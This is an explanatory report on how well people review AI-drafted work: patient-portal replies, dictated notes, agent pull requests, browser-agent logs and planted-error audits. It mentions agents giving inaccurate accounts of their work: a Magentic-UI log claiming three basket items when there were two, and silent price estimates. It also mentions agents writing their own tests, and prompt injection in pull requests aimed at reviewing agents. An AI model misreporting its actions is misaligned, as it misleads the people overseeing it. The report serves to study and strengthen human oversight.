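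In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors or harmful omissions. According to epocrates, a medical reference service that summarised the study, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, so the average catch rate was about one in three. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

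Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed 65% to 75% of the errors, so in roughly three out of ten reviews of faulty drafts they must have changed something but left the error in. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covered 35 studies, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every draft in live studies needed editing. That editing may not mean doctors reviewed the drafts carefully, because a doctor can shorten a draft and make its last line warmer without checking the dose.

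Biro and colleagues did not randomise doctors to work with or without drafts, so we can't tell from this test how many mistakes the same doctors would have made without them. The patients were also imaginary, which may have made the doctors less careful. The rarity of errors can't have been much of a problem, however, because more than one draft in five was faulty, far more than a doctor would expect in practice.

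### Dictated notes, where editing removed most errors

The most encouraging figures on human review come from dictation. O'Kane and colleagues cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. The figures are correct, but the original study shows that doctors accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's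 care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and doctors then cut the remaining errors by 49%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who were left with only the errors that a professional had already missed. The transcriptionists could also check the text by replaying the recording, and correcting text was their whole job. Doctors had to fit corrections around their other work, and half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature.

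Doctors did seem to focus on the errors that mattered, since they removed about half of the significant errors but only 29% of errors overall. Some doctors, though, must have barely glanced at the notes they signed. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they type question marks and leave a blank for the doctor to fill in. In 16 of the 217 signed notes, the blank was still there, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant.

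Many hospitals have since switched to systems in which doctors correct the software's text themselves, without a transcriptionist. The 7.8% figure does not measure how well that works.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

One error in Zhou's notes remained after both reviews. A doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN" ("as needed"). The software dropped "PRN", so according to the signed note, the patient was taking the drug every four hours regardless of pain. The sentence was still grammatical and medically possible, so nothing in it would have alerted a reader to the error.

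Omissions in a draft take longer to find than false statements, so a doctor with a minute to spare will catch fewer of them. If a draft gives the wrong dose, the doctor sees it and may remember the right one or look it up. To notice that something is missing, she has to work out what the draft should contain. That means going back to the patient's message and the record, or thinking the case through again, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

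Dartmouth's comparison of AI drafts with doctors' replies includes a message from a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was constantly nauseous. The AI replied that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked the draft only for false statements could miss that it didn't ask about pregnancy.

AI drafts often leave out questions a doctor would ask the patient. In Seegmiller and colleagues' data, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 30% asked about medications, compared with 2% and 5% of replies from models without special training or instructions. These models instead offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Part of the gap comes from the study's set-up, because many of the clinicians' replies were written for the study by paid experts who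 had a list of themes to refer to, and busy doctors may ask less. Training the models on the same themes raised their rates to 29% for symptoms and 20% for medications.

Omissions also outnumber inventions in AI-written visit notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained invented content, while 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts had content that the notes omitted. Inventions were more often serious. Reviewers judged that 44% of them could change a diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of omissions. At those rates, about one in five 30-sentence notes would contain a serious invention.

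The argument that reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors is stronger than the direct evidence for it. O'Kane and colleagues say only that omissions "may be" particularly difficult to identify. In Zhou's notes, missing words grew from 35% of all errors in the raw text to 41% in the signed version, which is consistent with the argument. But the doctors' review reduced missing words by 24% and wrongly added words by 18%, so at that stage the added words were, if anything, harder to remove. Most of these words were trivial, such as "the", so they are poor evidence of whether a reviewer would notice that a question was never asked.

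O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons, AI notes omitted less than clinicians' notes but invented more. A clinic that adopts an AI scribe may therefore get more complete records with a new kind of error in them. Better models may reduce omissions further. In the comparison of radiation oncology drafts, the hospital's own systems beat Epic's by more on completeness and empathy than on correctness.

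### How far this applies to AI agents

Doctors are about as qualified as reviewers get, and they are legally responsible for what they sign. The shop's worker has less training, and the developer who released code in a language he barely knew understood less of what he was approving. If doctors caught only a third of the errors in a test where faulty drafts were common, an organisation has little reason to assume that its own staff will do better just because they are competent. However, some agent errors, such as the £1,426 catering order, are much easier to spot.

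Time pressure is similar in both settings. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a primary care doctor's load at about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, or 36 seconds per message. That is enough time to read a draft but not to search the patient's record for anything the draft left out.

An agent's mistake can be harder to correct than an error in a message to a patient. A command that deletes a database, for example, does harm as soon as it runs. A patient who gets a puzzling reply can write back or ring the clinic, so some errors that pass review are still caught before they do harm.

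Omissions probably matter at least as much for agents, although none of the medical studies tested this. A developer asked to approve a change to the structure of a live database can read the command and confirm that it is correct, but she has to think to check whether the agent made a backup first.

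## What review costs in time and output

Review takes the reviewer's time, delays each draft until she gets to it, and interrupts her other work. The medical studies mostly measured the reviewer's time. Suppose a draft refund email arrives while the online shop's worker is at lunch. The customer waits an hour for a check that takes the worker six minutes.

Permission prompts take little time each but interrupt often. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that they require dozens or hundreds of decisions from developers each day. Participants in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per decision, so a hundred prompts would take about 13 minutes. If a developer also needed a minute to refocus after each prompt, which is an assumed figure, the total would be almost two hours. Any recovery longer than eight seconds would take more time than the decision itself. Finished drafts interrupt her less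 because she can review them together when she has a free half-hour, but they wait longer for approval.

### The limit on how much time an agent can save

Suppose that a task takes *H* minutes by hand. With an agent, the worker spends *P* minutes explaining the task, *L* minutes waiting for the draft and *V* minutes checking it. She spends all of those minutes even if the draft is perfect, so the work can speed up by a factor of at most

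*H* / (*P* + *L* + *V*)

Lijo compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job a machine can't speed up limits the gain on the whole job. If the shop's worker needs 14 minutes to write a difficult reply, and the agent's draft takes one minute to arrive and six to check, she can at best double her speed. If she could write the reply herself in five minutes, the agent slows her down. She can do other work while the agent writes, so *L* doesn't have to take up her own time, but the customer still has to wait.

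The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models it tested. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, and other professionals compared models' work with a human expert's on 220 of them. According to Lijo, who uses the paper's figures for GPT-5, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft, which the model wrote in about 4.5 minutes. Drafting and reviewing can therefore be at most 404/(4.5 + 109), or 3.56, times as fast as working by hand. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7.

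GDPval's own estimates of the speedup are much lower, at 1.12 to 1.39 times. GPT-5's work beat the expert's in 39% of comparisons. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases, she spends 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes on average, or about 360, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If she instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, she needs about 2.6 attempts and 291 minutes on average, which is 1.39 times as fast. The second figure assumes that each new draft is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful if the model failed because the task was too hard for it.

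These are 2025 results, and newer models write better drafts. The table applies the same arithmetic to higher acceptance rates, with GPT-5's times unchanged.

| Share of drafts the expert accepts | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.08 | 2.85 |
| 95% | 3.02 | 3.38 |
| 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

A better model helps a lot at first, but near the top of the range only faster checking makes much difference. For some office work, current models are not near the top. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional spreadsheets, the best of 20 model configurations from September 2026 passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median passed 19.3%. The test uses its own pass standard and did not measure time, so its rates don't belong in the table. But an expert who held drafts to that standard would have to fix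 or redo most of them.

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it claimed that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that such claims count only what it takes to run the model and leave out specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work. The lower estimates also set *P* to zero because GDPval supplied complete instructions, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what a task requires often takes effort in real life. For review time, the estimates use the time graders took to rank two or more pieces of work and justify their ranking, which may be longer than it takes to check one draft. The estimates also assume that the expert never accepts a bad draft.

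### When drafts arrive faster than one person can check them

The speed-up limit applies to a single draft. When many arrive, some also have to wait while others are checked. A worker who needs six minutes per draft can check ten an hour. If eight an hour arrive, she is idle a fifth of the time, but some drafts can still wait long because they don't arrive evenly. Three may come in within five minutes, and she can't check them during the quiet half-hour before they arrive.

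In the simplest queueing model, drafts arrive at random, review times vary, and one person takes the drafts in order. Let *μ* be the number she can check per hour and *λ* the number that arrive. A new draft finds *N* drafts ahead of it on average, and must wait for those and then for its own review, so its average time to release is *W* = (*N* + 1)/*μ* hours. The average number in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so *N* = *λW*. Combining the two equations gives

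*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

| Drafts arriving per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time to release | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If a reviewer can check 10 drafts an hour, an increase from eight drafts an hour to 9.5 adds 19% to her work but makes each draft take four times as long to get through review, including the wait. At 12 an hour, the backlog grows by two drafts every hour and would reach about 16 after an eight-hour day, which is more than an hour and a half of work.

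Real waits can be shorter or longer than this. If every draft took exactly six minutes to review and eight arrived an hour, the average time to release would be 18 minutes instead of 30. Agents that work at night make the waits longer. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving company, has research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. If the shop's worker found forty drafts at nine o'clock, she would not release the last one until one in the afternoon, even if no more came in.

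A backlog also gives her a strong reason to spend less time on each draft. Suppose 9.5 drafts arrive each hour and she cuts her average review time from six minutes to five. She can now check 12 an hour, and the average time to release falls from two hours to 24 minutes. But her catch rate drops from 70% to 63%, by the earlier search formula, if errors take five minutes to find on average. If 5% of drafts are faulty, she misses 18 errors per thousand drafts instead of 15.

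Saving a single minute may be a good trade. The shop sees the shorter queue the same day, while the three extra errors turn up weeks later among other complaints. But if the queue disappears, the shop may give the agent more work, and then the reviewer has to save another minute. At 20 drafts an hour, she must average less than three minutes each, which puts her catch rate below 45%, although nobody decided to lower the standard. The best checking time in the earlier example was 8.9 minutes, which would let her check fewer than seven drafts an hour.

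### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through a surge of this kind. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for coding tools without limiting their use. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, dating from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

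Developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI accounts for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

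The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
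| Reviewed by an automatic tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests after the surge, although the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 afterwards. On that scale, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many as before. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the additional pull requests passed either with a person's approval but no comment or without any human review. A reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting, so these counts don't show how closely people looked.

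Waiting times rose as the queueing model predicts. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them were merged without a human comment. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass its reviewers, who didn't get faster. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

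The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers opened more bug fixes than usual in the same project, but new features increased by nearly the same margin. These measures would probably have picked up a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The data also can't show why reverts stayed low. The reviews the company dropped may have caught little, the automatic tools may have caught the same problems, or the damage may take longer to appear.

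The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the drop matters at this volume of pull requests. For every nine pull requests that developers left unmerged before, they later left about 46. Some of these may still have been open when the study ended. The rest took up developers' and reviewers' time and added nothing to the product.

The gain in output, which He and colleagues treat as an upper bound, came from one company with unlimited tool budgets, many new projects and enthusiastic leadership. A company with a smaller gain would put less pressure on its reviewers.

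### How closely people review agents' code on GitHub

Public projects on GitHub offer far more data but less context. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 15.9% had a person take part in the review.

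In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's, so the low rate of human review was not specific to agents' code. But the content of the reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of comments on people's. A project that measures oversight by counting comments would count those instructions as review.

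Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review because their data can't distinguish the two. At the company that wanted to double its output, people silently approved about half of all pull requests, so the 61.4% could include a lot of code that somebody read.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests on GitHub merged several times faster than people's, with less discussion per line. At the company, AI-written code took longer. One reason for the difference may be that developers on GitHub can approve their own agents' code without waiting for a colleague. In 40.1% of cases, only the developer who had started the agent examined its work, while people's code went without an independent reviewer in 21.5% of cases. The company study also compared pull requests of similar size by the same author, so differences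 between developers or kinds of work were less likely to distort its result.

Researchers disagree about whether oversight is getting weaker. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more than half of the agents' pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% usual for people's code. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects made review compulsory while reviewers grew tired of it. The results also depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who started the agent counts, and less if she doesn't. GitHub doesn't count her approval towards the number a pull request requires.

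Evidence on the amount of work per review is similarly mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds but about 9% more human comments. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust an AI-written pull request less than a colleague's, but they described much the same checks for both. These are self-reports, and the GitHub data suggest that many pull requests get little checking.

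Reviewers also spend time on code that projects never merge. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 closed pull requests by agents from 2024 and 2025. Projects merged about 77% of them, from 38% for the coding agent Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many by people, and found that the agents' code was about as likely to introduce a bug, or less likely. This comparison leaves out the code that reviewers rejected, and it doesn't measure how many more bugs projects would have merged without review.

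### Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests

When Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, it claimed higher output as well as better safety. It reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs", but it does not explain whom it compared them with, over what period, or whether it adjusted for anything. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in reporting a high number.

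Users chose their own mode, as in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Those who turn on auto mode may write more code anyway, or work on newer projects where mistakes matter less. A study of AI coding tools found the same problem. Early adopters were already opening far more pull requests before they took up the tools, by almost two standard deviations. Simply comparing users with non-users would have counted that existing difference as an effect of the tools. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by switching randomly chosen teams to auto mode at different times and counting each team's pull requests before and after.

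Fewer prompts plausibly lead to more output, since an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can finish while its user is in a meeting. But the figure counts pull requests and doesn't measure how much they accomplished or how long they took to review. Auto mode replaces the prompts during the work but keeps the final check. In Anthropic's examples, engineers at Adobe and Nuro still receive finished pull requests to review.

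If the 25% increase were entirely real, a reviewer who can handle ten drafts an hour would get ten instead of eight, and her backlog would grow without limit.

### Whether people should stop reviewing code

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should drop mandatory human review for most changes and have a second agent check the code that the first one wrote. He notes that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for comments. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

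In his view, teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes, and agents can now do all of this more cheaply. He calls human review of AI-written code "a dead end" for two further reasons. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, so the reviewer ends up approving whatever passes the tests. The reviewer also can't speed up when the agent does, so review becomes the bottleneck.

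The company study supports the bottleneck argument. It only partly supports the charge of rubber-stamping, because approvals without comments doubled per reviewer while reviews with comments held steady. Monperrus's paper contains no new data, and its evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker than its evidence that people can't keep up. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real projects until the tests pass. But a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has reported, sometimes in code that passes every test.

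Monperrus also cites Microsoft research that concluded that human reviews seldom find deep bugs and are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If so, an agent that finds more bugs doesn't replace most of what review provides. He answers that agents can write explanations and update documentation with every change. But reviewers learn about the code because they have to read it before approving it, and nobody has to read an agent's explanation. He concedes that teams may lose informal conversation and suggests making up for it with pair programming and mentoring, which would use some of the hours saved.

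Many developers share these worries about lost knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review and used language models to help analyse a sample of 3,100. Some writers agree that agents can take over. Others fear that developers will stop understanding their own systems, that they will burn out if they spend their days reviewing instead of programming, or that volunteers who run open-source projects will get more poor contributions than they can handle. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect of AI depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. Their sources are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools and some possibly written by AI, so they show the range of arguments but can't show which are right.

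Security is the hardest objection for Monperrus. A reviewing agent may miss the kinds of flaw that similar models tend to write, so he proposes using several independent models and specialised security reviewers. This helps only if the models miss different things. In Anthropic's trial, even people did worse than usual on the commands that the automatic reviewer had missed. A pull request can also carry a prompt injection aimed at the reviewing agent. Monperrus admits that nobody has a complete defence against this, so code from strangers is a poor place to start removing human reviewers.

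His case is much stronger for routine changes by a company's own staff. When output triples and a person must approve everything, reviewers will either build up a long queue or approve many changes without reading them. That makes mandatory review of everything hard to defend, but it doesn't establish that automatic review is good enough. A company could test this by randomly assigning some routine changes to an automatic reviewer alone and others to both an automatic reviewer and a person, then counting the defects that surface over the following year.

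For now, He et al. advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can merge without a person. The company they studied had a target only for the number of merged pull requests, and met it while the share of its code that no person had reviewed roughly tripled.

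## How to catch more errors for the same reviewing time

A company can catch more errors without hiring more reviewers by choosing more carefully which drafts to review and by making the errors in those drafts easier to find. Experiments support several methods, but little of this evidence comes from people supervising agents in their daily work.

### Fewer and better-chosen drafts

Suppose the online shop's workers have 5,000 minutes to review 1,000 drafts. The agent is wrong in 20% of the 200 drafts about customs fees and in 1% of the 800 about delivery dates, so 48 drafts are faulty. An error takes five minutes to find on average. By the earlier search formula, the workers catch about 30 errors if they spend five minutes on every draft. If they spend 17 minutes on each customs draft and two on each delivery draft, they catch about 41 in the same 5,000 minutes.

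The gain depends on knowing which kind of draft is more likely to be wrong. If both kinds were equally likely to be wrong, the uneven split would catch only about 22 errors. The shop therefore needs to audit a sample of approved drafts of each kind before it shifts its workers' time.

Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the READY evaluation, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to identify before review.

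Cutting requests does not help if people approve the remaining ones too easily. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants with rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than those who decided on every action, a difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes they spent setting the rules. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

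### What people missed in an agent's log

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research tool for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, each action with an explanation, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors with the tool in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

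In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

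Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, and several read it only when something in the final answer seemed wrong. A plausible estimate gave them no reason to look. The log could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They took almost nine minutes per task with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the others. Each summary was used for different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of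 the gap.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but hides the error inside one of them.

### A clearer display that raised confidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the full log and compared this display with the standard one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

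| | Standard log | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (interval includes 0) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

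With the new display, accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, so the new display did not help participants catch more errors.

The display may have helped participants find errors faster, by about 40 seconds, but chance could explain that difference. The largest effect was a rise in confidence among participants who missed an error, and its interval only just excludes zero. The study had too few participants to rule out that the display substantially helps or harms accuracy.

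The researchers wrote the display's notes by hand, and a program that generated them might do worse. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. When the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A safer design would show a tick only when a separate program had checked the requirement.

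### Reviewing a result instead of every step

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. This interrupts her only once and lets her see how the changes relate, which she can't do from a single command. Many companies still stop their agents often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

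Reviewing an agent's work in batches suits work that stays in the agent's own workspace, but irreversible actions still need approval beforehand. It fails when the batch is too large to review properly. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tried to avoid this by dividing work into small pieces that they could test separately.

They also said that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they still felt they had to review all of the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A list of changes since the last review would save much of that time, as long as ordinary software produces it rather than the agent.

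### Evidence that is quick to check

Sources, a list of changes or test results can help a reviewer check a draft if they take little work to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the task.

When the agent drafts a message about a late parcel, a link to the carrier's tracking entry lets the shop's worker check the date in seconds. If the agent instead writes a paragraph explaining why the date is right, she has more to read but no source to check the date against.

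Experiments on showing sources have had mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. In the second Magentic-UI study, however, some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence. Sources also don't show what the agent failed to find, which participants asked to see. The shop's drafts could include a line such as "no customs record found".

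Test results are quick to read, but they miss faults the tests don't check for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when a defect passed the checks, they often missed it and still felt confident.

Reviewers who missed a defect had run generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would reveal it, or misread evidence that did. Before a change is approved, a team could ask each reviewer to try at least one input she chose because the code might fail on it.

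### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews show how experienced developers divide their attention when they have to decide for themselves. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. This is a sensible use of limited time, for the same reason that the shop's workers should spend longer on customs fees.

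Some of the developers' other habits are riskier. Besides trusting the plan, they treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That could work if the tests captured everything the product should do, but people would have to review the tests as carefully as code. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass.

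Developers also skimmed lists of functions, the agent's summaries, or diagrams they had asked it to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is a poor way to find a wrong condition inside a function. Summaries may also leave out what the agent got wrong.

In areas they didn't know, some developers simply trusted the agent. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their reports agreed. Agreement is most useful when the agents make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they share the same misconceptions, both could be wrong close to 10% of the time.

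Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since a developer who checked everything would lose much of the time the agent saved her. But interviews can't measure how many errors each shortcut lets through, so a company can't use the interviews to decide which shortcuts to allow.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

The software can have the reviewer enter her own answer before it shows the agent's draft, so that the draft doesn't anchor her judgment. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. If the shop's worker enters £25 as the compensation due and the draft offers £40, she has a reason to look at the order again.

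According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three cognitive forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers who most need the help.

The technique also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. If the worker had to write a whole reply first, the draft would save her no time, so it makes more sense to ask her for one important fact.

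The same idea might help with omissions. Before opening the draft, a doctor could note what she would ask a nauseous patient, and a draft that didn't mention pregnancy would then stand out. The medical studies described earlier did not test this.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of test in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They also recommend replaying real past cases. Someone first works out the right answer with plenty of time, and the company then checks whether reviewers reach it under a normal workload.

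Suppose the shop plants 40 errors and its workers catch 26. The estimated catch rate is 26/40, or 65%. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.65 × 0.35/40) ≈ 0.075

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 15 percentage points, in each direction, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If 5% of the agent's drafts are faulty, reviewers would miss between 10 and 25 errors in every 1,000 drafts.

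With this result, the shop can use its log of corrections to estimate how many errors workers miss. If workers correct 4% of drafts and catch 65% of errors, the agent is wrong in about 6.2% of drafts (4/0.65), and 2.2% go out with an error. Across the interval, the share that goes out with an error ranges from 1% to 4%. That range is wide, but it excludes the earlier worst case, in which the agent was wrong 20% of the time and workers caught only a fifth of its errors. The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the agent's own.

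Halving the margin of error takes four times as many planted errors. Forty per person are also too few to rank workers. If one worker caught 26 of 40 and a colleague caught 31, the colleague would be 12.5 percentage points ahead, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 20 points.

Planting errors too often distorts the test, because people find errors more easily when errors are common. Forty planted errors among 1,000 drafts would nearly double the shop's error rate. Planting one in every 200 drafts would distort the test less, but a worker who checks eight drafts an hour would need about 125 eight-hour days to see all 40. A team of five could finish in five weeks, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole.

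The planted errors also have to be hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them at once. Making good ones often required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The shop could likewise delete a question that a reply should include.

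That test did not count false alarms, but the shop's test should, and it should also include errors that customers have reported. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The software must hold back a planted error even if the worker approves it, or the test will send a wrong answer to a customer.

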